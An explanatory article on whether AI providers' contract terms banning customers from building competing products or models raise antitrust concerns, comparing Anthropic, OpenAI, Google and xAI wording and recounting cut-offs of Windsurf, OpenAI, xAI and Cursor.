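# Contract Bans on Building Competing Applications with AI Models: Do They Raise Antitrust Concerns?

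## Why do AI companies compete with their own customers?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell other businesses access to them. Their contracts vary in wording but forbid customers to use that access to build rival models, and Anthropic's terms extend the ban to competing products and services in general. These terms are no-compete clauses like those in employment contracts, except that they bind paying customers instead of departing employees. They have become an antitrust question because the companies now sell finished software as well, and so compete with their own customers.

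### The layers of the industry

*Antitrust & AI supply chains*, by the competition-law scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, traces the chain of suppliers through which generative AI reaches its users. Nvidia supplies most of the specialised chips. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power, and other firms gather or own the data. AI providers use all of this to train foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many uses. A bank's model that can only predict which borrowers will default is not a foundation model. The last layer consists of applications, the products people use directly, such as a coding assistant or a tool that drafts contracts.

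In Stucke and Ezrachi's picture of a competitive market, each layer has several rivals and no firm is active at more than one. Many healthy industries would fail this demanding benchmark, and the AI industry does fail it. Google, for example, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into search, Gmail and Maps.

An application developer is a company whose product runs on a model, often one it pays an AI provider to use. The developer's software usually sends requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on machines the provider controls and sends back an answer. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. In October 2026 Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million tokens received. At those prices, a developer whose coding tool sends 50,000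 tokens of a customer's program and gets 2,000 tokens back pays 24 cents, and a busy programmer may trigger hundreds of such requests in a day.

The alternative to buying access to a model is training one, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). Few startups have that money. In the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a well-known startup programme, nine in ten companies had built their business around AI from the start, and nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models. Buying access makes sense for each of them, but it leaves the provider in control of the price, speed and quality of the model their product is built on.

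### Why providers move into applications

AI models are expensive to build and run. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing in the coming years, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

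AI providers worry that buyers can switch to a rival's model. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) sets out the argument that rival models are converging in ability and any rich competitor can copy an innovation quickly, so models start to look like a commodity. People buy commodities on price because one seller's version is as good as another's, which leaves sellers with thin margins. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, concluded that providers need revenue from applications to justify what they spend on data centres. The market analyst Paul Kedrosky similarly said that "applications become the margin layer."

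The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's accounts do not fit it neatly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. Mowshowitz finds that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months, and cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. A firm selling a commodity at cost would not produce these results. However, they cover models and applications together, so they do not show which of the two earns the money. Mowshowitz also partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to models that users liked less than the competition's. If so, buyers see differences between models and switch when those differences change.

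That second fact gives a provider a reason to want applications even if its models are profitable today. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on performance tests has a half-life of six to twelve months. An application's advantage lasts longer, because a company that has built a coding tool into its software testing and release systems and cleared it with its compliance department will not replace it when a rival model scores a few points higher. A provider that sells only models must win its customers again with each release.

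### Claude Code and Cursor

The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, released in March 2023. It relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's startup fund was an early investor. *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue grew to $500 million by May 2025 and $2 billion by February 2026.

Anthropic benefited from the arrangement. In a 2025 post on Cursor's forum, *Anthropic cannot sustain additional slow request traffic on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger (amanrs) wrote that Cursor was "without a doubt their largest customer." A Chinese-language history of Cursor by Bao (鲍), *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, repeats an estimate that Cursor at first supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, but the only source for that large a share is one unnamed employee. Anthropic did depend heavily on a few customers, though.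 Schmalbach (2026), in *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?*, notes that two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, which took an instruction and wrote the code itself, whereas Cursor had begun as a tool that helped programmers write code faster. According to Bao, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's management that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial venture. A year later Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion on an annualised basis, about half a billion more than Cursor.

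Part of Claude Code's advantage was price. Garfinkle wrote that Cursor in effect "pays retail" for models that Anthropic "gets wholesale." Whenever a Cursor subscriber used Claude, Cursor paid Anthropic a price that included Anthropic's profit, while for Claude Code Anthropic had to cover only the cost of running the model. An investor told Garfinkle that Anthropic was "trying to drown out Cursor." The low prices may also have a more innocent explanation. A firm that makes both the model and the application can drop one of the two profit margins and charge users less, which economists generally count as a benefit of combining the two. Claude Code's prices would be low under either explanation, so the prices alone cannot show which is right.

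Cursor's finances cast some doubt on the idea that the profit is in applications. One of its backers complained to Garfinkle of "burning $1 to make 90 cents." Applications may be profitable mainly for companies that do not have to buy their models from someone else.

Cursor drew that lesson and developed its own model, Composer, which Bao traces to Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes for others to build on. It also raised its prices. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some business customers left for Claude Code, while others turned to open-source tools instead. In August 2026 Cursor sold itself to SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, for $60 billion according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). Cursor (2026) said the sale would give it more computing power to train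 stronger models of its own.

The two companies' positions have since become almost symmetrical. New Cursor plans, on sale since October 12, 2026, include Grok, while Claude costs extra from the first request. Schmalbach, who is building his own coding tool, expects many users to stop choosing Claude as a result. Anthropic still sells to Cursor, which is now a subsidiary of a rival model developer.

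### Distillation and open-weight models

A customer can become a rival in models as well as in applications, and the cheapest way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. A developer sends the stronger model a great many questions, stores the answers, and trains a smaller or weaker model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the hard part, so the imitation costs far less than the original did. Anyone with API access can collect the answers, which is why providers' terms deal so extensively with what customers do with outputs. Customers can also reduce their dependence on a provider by using an open-weight model, such as Kimi. The maker of such a model publishes its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) so that others can run it on machines they choose. A developer who has downloaded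 the model can keep a product running without the maker's continued cooperation. Brookings finds that startups and independent developers are receptive to cheap Chinese models of this kind, though programmers at large companies use them little. In PitchBook's view, these models narrow the gap in test scores but don't match the support and integration that big customers pay for.

### Agreements and the conduct of one firm

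Competition law in the United States and the European Union treats agreements between firms separately from the conduct of a single powerful firm. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Because every contract restrains someone, courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but exempts those that bring sufficient benefits and share them fairly with consumers.

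Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can apply to a company acting alone. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, and Article 102 prohibits a firm that holds a dominant position from abusing it. Both depend on the company's market power, so a company with a modest share of its market may do many things by itself that it could not lawfully agree on with a competitor.

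A horizontal restraint is an agreement between rivals to limit competition, as when two makers of coding tools fix a common price. American courts condemn the worst of these without examining their effects. A vertical restraint is a limit on competition agreed between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a supplier and its customer. Courts usually weigh its harms against its benefits, because a supplier normally wants its customers to sell more. Anthropic and Cursor are related in both ways, since Anthropic sells models to Cursor and also competes with it in selling coding tools.

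Market power is the ability to profitably raise prices or worsen terms. Suppose a provider charges each of its 100 customers $100 and spends $60 on serving each one, earning $4,000. If it raises the price to $105, it earns $45 per customer and comes out ahead as long as at least 89 of them stay. Whether that many would stay depends on how easily they can switch, and observers of AI disagree about this. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the industry, cites the economist Jason Furman's description of the market for language models as "fiercely competitive," but argues that investments and supply deals among the leading companies weaken their reasons to compete.

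Foreclosure means closing off so much of a market's customers or supplies that rivals can no longer compete effectively. A provider that refuses to sell its model to a competing application is attempting to foreclose supplies, and whether this is profitable depends partly on how many of the rival's subscribers switch to the provider's own application. In an invented example, the provider earns $3 a month from the model use of each of the rival's subscribers and $10 a month from each subscriber to its own application. If it cuts the rival off, it loses $3 for each of the rival's subscribers and gains $10 for each who switches, so the refusal is profitable only if more than 30% switch. If the rival can replace the model within a week, most subscribers will stay and the provider will lose money. Brookings makes the same point about the present market, noting that a developer who loses Claude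 can turn to models from OpenAI or Google, or to an open-weight one. That protection is limited, because the American providers might all exclude the same developers. A provider could also attempt foreclosure without refusing outright, by raising the price or slowing the service.

A no-compete clause is hard to classify under this scheme. In form it is plainly an agreement, because the customer accepts the provider's terms and gives up the freedom to build a certain kind of product with what it buys. That would make it a vertical restraint, which belongs under section 1 or Article 101. But nobody negotiated the clause. The provider wrote one text for thousands of customers, and most of them clicked a button to accept it. In substance, the provider may only have announced whom it will not serve, and American law in particular gives even a monopolist wide freedom to choose its customers. The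 classification can decide a case. A developer who sues a provider with a third of the market would very probably lose under section 2 because the provider has no monopoly. The developer would then need a court to accept that the clause is an agreement before the court considered its effect on competition.

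## What do the contracts forbid customers to build?

Anthropic forbids customers to build competing products and services, while OpenAI and Google forbid only competing models. xAI, SpaceX's AI business, forbids competing models and services. The companies' bans differed in the same way at the start of 2026. The difference is large for most customers, because nearly all build products and few train models.

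The four providers' bans cover what customers do with the service, or with the text and code it returns. None forbids competing in general, so a customer can normally build a rival product with its own programmers, or on another company's model, without breaching its contract. The bans also seem to end sooner than an employee's no-compete clause, which matters most after the employee leaves. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists its ban among the terms that outlast the contract, although Anthropic adds that any provision continues if its purpose requires it.

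### The wording

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from attempting to "access the Services to build a competing product or service." The word "including" introduces two examples, training competing AI models and reselling the service. Under another provision, "including" does not limit what comes before it, which weakens any argument that the ban covers only models. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, gives June 17, 2025 as the effective date, and its *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* reproduces the same ban from May 2026.

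Anthropic does not define "competing" or say what the customer's product must compete with. The terms cover its API and its Team and Enterprise plans, as well as Claude Code when a customer reaches it through either. A coding tool built with Claude is therefore a competing product on any ordinary reading. Cursor would be in breach if it bought access on the standard terms, though a customer of its size may well have negotiated its own. Anthropic also included the ban in its terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) and in undated terms for Amazon's Bedrock service.

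In the May 2025 text of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use output, meaning whatever the model returns, to develop AI models that compete with "OpenAI's products and services." That covers distillation. Read literally, it also covers a company that has an OpenAI model write the training code for a rival model, since code is output too. The version that the US government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026, as published by OpenAI, has an identical clause. The standard agreement now in force dates from January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and the only change it reports from the May 2025 text is to the heading.

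OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated on November 13, add no ban on competing applications, but they show that OpenAI has expanded into healthcare, financial services, website building and agents that act for businesses. Each new product widens the class of models that compete with "OpenAI's products and services." OpenAI (2023) already had a ban in nearly the same words, but a company that used OpenAI's output to train a small model for hospital paperwork would have had little to worry about then. Now that OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Healthcare, that company has more reason to worry that its model competes with OpenAI's products.

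Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since March 23, forbid customers to use the service to develop "models that compete with the Services." Google's examples of those services are the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website for building with its models, so the ban is narrower than one covering everything Google sells. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade the use of other Google AI services to develop any "machine learning models or related technology," whether they competed or not. Gemini API customers also accept the general terms that Google (2021) applies to all its developer services. Customers who use Gemini through Google Cloud have a separate contract.

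ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development* (2026) quotes xAI's general terms of May 5, 2026, which forbid using the service or its output to develop "models or services that compete with xAI." The ban covers competition with the whole company. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which gives xAI a stronger reason to treat other coding tools as competitors under the same wording.

| Provider and text | What the customer may not use | What it may not build | Competing with what | Whom it binds |
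|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, services agreement | Output | AI models | OpenAI's products and services | Businesses and developers, who must also hold their own users to it |
| Google, Gemini API terms | The service | Models | The Gemini API, AI Studio and related developer services | Developers using either one |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | The service | Any product or service, including models | Undefined | API, Team and Enterprise customers |
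| xAI, general terms | The service or its output | Models or services | xAI | Users under the general terms |

### A legal research tool

Suppose a firm buys access to a provider's model in January and uses it to write a legal research tool, which it starts selling in March. The tool also sends each lawyer's question to the model and displays the answer. In September the provider launches its own legal research product. Has the firm broken its contract, and if so, when?

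If the provider is OpenAI or Google, it never has, because the tool is an application and both companies allow customers to offer applications built on their models. That may change if the firm saves the model's answers and trains its own model on them so that it can stop paying the provider. OpenAI's ban would then apply only if a legal model competes with something OpenAI sells. OpenAI could argue that it does even before September, because ChatGPT answers legal questions, and the firm would struggle to deny it after the launch. Google would have a weaker case, since a model that works only inside the firm's tool is no substitute for the Gemini API.

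OpenAI also makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, so long as the customer doesn't distribute them or sell them to others. The firm could train a model on OpenAI's output to sort judgments by topic for its own staff, but it is less clear whether it could use that model in a product it sells. When Gemini answers draw on Google Search, Google forbids customers to train on the results or use the links to build an index, both of which a legal research company might well want to do.

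Anthropic's terms are harder to apply. The firm was most likely not in breach before September, because Anthropic had no legal research product when the firm wrote its tool, and the same terms permit customers to use Claude to power products that they sell. Anthropic could reply that the tool competed with Claude from the start, since Claude already answered legal questions. But almost every product built on Claude does something that Claude can do when asked, so that reading would forbid almost all the products the terms permit.

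After September, much depends on the word "build." Anthropic uses a different verb, "power," for running a product on Claude, which suggests that the firm may keep sending lawyers' questions to the model. But software companies usually keep changing their products, and the first time the firm uses Claude to add a feature after the launch, it is accessing the service to build a product that now competes with Anthropic's. The firm did the same thing in March, before Anthropic entered its market. Anthropic's terms don't exempt products that existed before a launch or require Anthropic to warn affected customers.

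Oddly, this reading gives a firm that wrote its tool by hand and runs it on Claude a better defence than a firm that wrote its tool with Claude and runs it on Gemini. Anthropic could argue that a tool is partly built out of Claude if all its replies come from Claude. An arbitrator might accept that, but it would make the distinction between building a tool with Claude and powering it with Claude almost meaningless.

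Under xAI's general terms the result is similar, because "develop" raises the same question as "build." Those terms also forbid reselling output, which a tool that charges lawyers for answers written by Grok arguably does from its first day, whatever xAI later launches. xAI's separate enterprise terms, as of early 2026, went further and forbade any use of the service that helps a customer develop a product similar to xAI's or supply one to others. An enterprise customer would therefore be in breach from the day xAI launched a similar product, even if the customer never changed its code again.

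The provider may be able to cut off a customer without winning any of these arguments. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer is violating the ban, and accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. It may also end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Google reserves the right to withdraw access at any time and for any reason. OpenAI has less freedom under its May 2025 text. It may suspend a customer immediately for a violation, but during the agreed term it may terminate only if the customer commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 30 days, becomes insolvent, or closes. OpenAI's narrower ban therefore protects customers with long contracts, because launching a rival application does not give OpenAI grounds to terminate.

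The firm's exposure to damages also varies by provider. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits for both sides and cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, so suspension would hurt the firm more than a claim for money. OpenAI's terms do not exclude lost profits when a customer breaches the use restrictions, but they still cap liability at 12 months' payments unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberately training a rival model on OpenAI's output could well count as wilful misconduct. Anthropic transfers any rights it has in Claude's output subject to the customer's compliance with the terms, so a firm in breach might have to argue about who owns the code that Claude wrote for it.

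### Resale, reverse engineering and changes to the terms

Resale rules determine how much a customer must add to a model before selling it. OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts and from trading API keys. Anthropic requires its approval for resale, a condition missing from an earlier version of the clause. Google forbids an application that "functions substantially the same as the APIs." A rebranded chat window sold for a monthly fee comes close to breaking this rule, but a research tool with its own database of court judgments does not.

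The May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbade customers to use Gemini to power another API. The March 2026 version omits this ban, so a firm may now sell other developers a legal research API that runs on Gemini, as long as it is more than a copy of Google's API.

All three companies forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions from the outside. OpenAI's definition includes "model extraction or stealing attacks," in which someone questions a model systematically to reconstruct it. Google forbids attempts to extract or replicate any component of the service, such as the parameter weights. Anthropic forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services." "Duplicate" is a loose term, and the ban applies however the customer made the copy, so a customer that wrote a close imitation of Claude Code entirely by hand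 could be in breach. This is the only ban that may apply to work done without the provider's help.

The providers can also change these rules on their own. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them or notifies the customer, and do not apply retroactively. Google gives at least 30 days' notice, except for changes made for legal reasons or to cover new functions, and treats continued use as consent. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice only for updates that it alone judges to affect customers materially. If a customer has signed an individual order form, later changes generally do not apply to that order.

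OpenAI or Google could thus extend its ban to competing applications in about a month, and most customers could only accept the change or leave. So far, Google has narrowed its wording since 2023, while Anthropic has added a restriction on resale. Anthropic can also widen its ban without notice by launching a product.

### Ordinary software contracts

Terms that bar users from copying a service are older than generative AI. Google's general developer terms date from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to ConductAtlas, Google Maps has a comparable rule that a customer's application may not replicate or substantially mirror Google Maps or Google Earth, but customers may use the mapping service for anything else. Google Cloud's terms target rivals more directly. Customers may test its services and, on certain conditions, publish the results, but they need Google's consent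 to do so on behalf of another very large cloud company.

How common no-compete clauses are across the software industry is harder to establish. ConductAtlas places xAI's ban in a type of clause that it finds on 282 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The same type also includes the dating app Tinder's rule against displaying phone numbers and email addresses, so the count doesn't measure how many companies forbid competing products. The older examples support only the narrower claim that software companies were already forbidding customers to use a service to reproduce that same service.

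Anthropic's ban differs from these even where the wording is similar. A developer who uses Google's maps knows what Google Maps is and can avoid competing with it. But a foundation model can help write almost any kind of software, and the company that owns it keeps moving into new kinds. A customer deciding today what to build over the next two years therefore cannot be sure what will count as a "competing product."

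### What providers may learn from their customers

No provider promises in return not to compete with its customers. Under Google's general terms, the customer acknowledges that Google "may develop products or services that may compete" with the customer's application. Google describes this line as a clarification in its summary of changes, which is fair, since a company needs no permission to enter a market. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no promise to stay out of customers' markets either. The providers do make promises about data.

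Anthropic may not train models on what business customers submit or receive. It must also keep that material confidential and may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. OpenAI may use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and may not use it to develop or improve its services unless the customer agrees. OpenAI's terms for government buyers also bar any other use "for commercial advantage," a phrase that does not appear in its May 2025 standard terms.

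Google makes a similar promise not to use prompts and answers to improve its products, but generally only to customers who pay. On the free allowance, Google may use them to develop its own products, and human reviewers may read them. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid terms even when they pay nothing.

These promises cover the legal research firm's standing instructions to the model, which are the most valuable thing the firm sends. The instructions may contain months of work on how to search case law and check citations. If Anthropic's product team read them and copied the method, Anthropic would breach its duty of confidence.

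But a provider can learn a lot without reading prompts. It knows from its invoices which customers are growing and how fast. Google's terms for paying customers expressly exclude usage details, such as the number of tokens in each request, from its promise on prompts and answers. Anthropic's ban on training covers inputs and outputs, which don't include billing totals. Anthropic did not need to see Cursor's code to know from its growth that programmers would pay for AI that writes software. Google's general terms also let it monitor use of its APIs to improve its products, and access and use a customer's application, for example to look for security problems. Where those terms conflict with the Gemini terms, the Gemini terms prevail.

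Customers also give the providers information through feedback, which all three companies may use without paying for it. If the legal research firm complains that the model confuses appeals with first-instance judgments, it tells the provider what a good legal product must get right.

A customer that suspects copying would struggle to prove it, because it cannot see how the provider developed its product, and the duty of confidence does not cover information the provider developed independently. Even if the customer succeeded, it would recover little under Anthropic's standard terms. Suppose a firm paid Anthropic $200,000 over the past year and lost $5 million in profits when Anthropic used its instructions to build a competing tool. The terms exclude the lost profits and cap any other damages at $200,000, though the firm could still ask for an order to stop the misuse. OpenAI's May 2025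 terms are somewhat better for customers because they do not exclude lost profits after a breach of confidence. They still cap damages at 12 months' payments unless OpenAI acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

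## When have providers cut customers off, and what followed?

Between June 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to OpenAI, xAI and the coding startup Windsurf. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, but reversed the decision before Cursor lost access to any models. None of the four was simply an independent developer whose application competed with the provider's. OpenAI and xAI trained foundation models themselves, SpaceX had just bought Cursor, and OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

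### Windsurf

Windsurf sold a code editor with built-in AI models, much like Cursor's. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. On June 3 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly, with less than five days' notice. Brookings dates the cut-off to April, when news of the sale talks emerged.

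Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Anthropic did not publicly accuse Windsurf of breaching its terms.

Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since it was trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers and companies that Windsurf was. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, Google hired Mohan, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought what remained of Windsurf. Cognition announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again. Windsurf and Devin both competed with Claude Code, but OpenAI no longer stood to own Windsurf. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, a larger competitor, throughout.

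Windsurf found some Claude capacity through other companies that host the model, but said it was not enough. It stopped offering Claude to free-plan users unless they supplied their own API key, and it discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six weeks later, Cognition bought Windsurf and said the company had $82 million in annualised revenue, with revenue from large companies doubling every quarter. These figures come from the buyer and partly reflect the months before the cut-off. They make a collapse unlikely, but some users may well have left.

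### OpenAI and GPT-5

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models in coding, writing and safety before launching GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms. Of the four episodes, this one comes closest to a plain application of the no-compete clause, which lists training a competing model as an example of a prohibited use.

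OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice in the industry, and Anthropic's ban does not mention testing. Suppose OpenAI gave the same 1,000 programming problems to Claude and GPT-5. If it only published the two scores, it would be comparing products rather than building one. But if its researchers picked out the problems that only Claude solved and trained GPT-5 on similar ones, Claude would have helped to build GPT-5, even though none of Claude's answers went into the training data. Anthropic would receive the same 1,000 requests in both cases, so it could not tell from them whether OpenAI was in breach.

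Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, so it evidently did not regard testing as a breach in itself. OpenAI called the cutoff disappointing, since its own API remained open to Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so it lost access to Claude too late for this to delay that model much.

### xAI's use of Claude through Cursor

xAI's engineers used Claude through Cursor, which let its users choose among several companies' models. Brookings reports that xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked that access. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that according to Cursor this was a new policy towards all of Anthropic's major competitors.

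Cursor was Anthropic's customer for this use of Claude, so Anthropic was enforcing its policy against a customer's customer, which is harder than closing an account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the company does not fully prevent rivals from using its models internally. A rival's engineers can reach Claude through any product that offers it, and Anthropic may see only the product's name.

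Wu expected xAI to lose productivity but thought the loss would push it to develop its own coding models and tools. xAI did so, though it was already working on coding models before the block. By July 2026 Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February and bought Cursor in August, so xAI now belonged to the same group as Cursor, where it had lost access to Claude.

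### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to cut off Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on November 12. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Until the cutoff, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

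OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of wrongdoing, but said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026, in testimony about distilling OpenAI's models, that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns the customer. Some commentators overlooked this. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) states that neither company had named a contractual mechanism, though OpenAI's notice refers to one. The article usefully distinguishes a clause that ends a contract automatically from a supplier's own judgment about a new owner. OpenAI's clause let it choose whether to cancel, and it based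 that choice on its opinion of Musk's companies.

Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Musk responded, "I couldn't care less," while Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that Truell also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure. Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

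The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12 and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. By then SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

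The settlement is easier to explain if OpenAI mainly feared distillation, because better protection of its outputs would address that fear. If OpenAI had only wanted to hurt a competitor, as observers had suspected, it would have had little reason to restore its models and add its newest one. The analyst firm IDC had argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The threat may also have been a bargaining tool. SpaceX accepted tighter terms after more than three months of facing the loss of a supplier, and it might not have accepted them otherwise.

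### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI changed its usage policies to require its review and approval of services that give other people direct access to its models, effective November 20. The rule covers model routers, which forward a developer's requests to any of several companies' models through one account, and AI gateways, which do a similar job for companies that want to control and record their staff's use of models. A developer that only uses a model inside its own product's features does not need approval under this rule, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). For example, a service that sells lawyers an API key for GPT needs approval, but a legal research tool that answers questions with GPT does not.

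OpenAI says its concern is safety. Some of its protections, such as refusing harmful requests, are built into the model and work wherever it runs. Others depend on people and systems that detect suspicious traffic and investigate abuse, and these work badly if an intermediary sends thousands of users' requests through one account. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese article on the resale business, approved services must maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate possible violations, and refuse users whom OpenAI or another approved service has banned.

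Users of the cheapest resellers also have reasons to welcome some control. Huxiu cites an audit in which models accessed through resellers performed up to 47% worse than the same models bought from OpenAI. Nearly 46% of the audit's identity tests failed, which suggests some resellers supplied a different model from the one they advertised. Some resellers charged 5% to 30% of the official price by drawing on pools of cheap accounts.

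Huxiu thinks lost revenue mattered more to OpenAI than quality. Its main example is b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which more than two million people have signed up for. Customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, so b.ai cannot easily investigate violations, and Huxiu expects it to change its business substantially or give up GPT. Huxiu thinks OpenAI stopped short of banning all resellers because they bring in customers it cannot easily reach and can help it detect distillation. Huxiu also expects the cost of approval to protect large routers such as OpenRouter from smaller ones.

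The rule gives OpenAI some control over routers, which make it easier for developers to switch to another provider. A developer who connects directly to OpenAI must open another account and rewrite some code to try Claude, while one using a router may only have to change the model's name in a setting. If OpenAI refuses to approve a router, the router can still offer Claude and Gemini, but it will be less useful to developers who sometimes need GPT. The rule does not make approval depend on whether a router competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI may well approve most reputable ones. By early December the rule had applied for only two weeks, too short a time to show how OpenAI will use its power to refuse.

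### Cut-offs over conduct and over ownership

Anthropic acted against OpenAI and xAI because of how they used Claude while developing rival models. With Windsurf and Cursor, the provider objected instead to the customer's actual or expected owner.

| Customer | Ground for the cut-off | Accused of breaking the terms? | Notice | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Expected sale to OpenAI | No | Under five days | Returned in July 2025, under a different buyer |
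| OpenAI, August 2025 | Use of Claude before the launch of GPT-5 | Yes | Not disclosed | Anthropic promised to allow benchmarking and safety tests |
| xAI, January 2026 | Competing model developer using Claude through Cursor | Not publicly | Not disclosed | Claude remained in Cursor, which SpaceX later bought |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | No | 76 days | OpenAI extended the deadline, then signed a new agreement |

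The two grounds overlap. OpenAI objected to SpaceX largely because it predicted that SpaceX would break its terms, including the ban on training competing models. In effect, OpenAI was enforcing its no-compete clause against a company that had not yet breached it. Anthropic may have had a similar worry about Windsurf, since an OpenAI subsidiary with a large supply of Claude's answers would have been well placed to distil Claude.

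A developer can avoid a cut-off over conduct by obeying the terms, at least where they are clear, but Cursor's programmers could not have prevented a decision about SpaceX by being careful. The risk of such a decision also affects a startup's sale price. A buyer that competes with the startup's main supplier has to allow for losing that supplier, so it will offer less or insist on a cheaper contract first. SpaceX bought Cursor anyway, but it could use Grok to replace whatever it lost.

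A provider that objects to a customer's owner may be able to cut the customer off without a no-compete clause. OpenAI relied on its right to cancel after a change of control, and Anthropic can end a standard contract without giving a reason. Even if a court had struck down every ban on competing products, Cursor would still have lost OpenAI's models.

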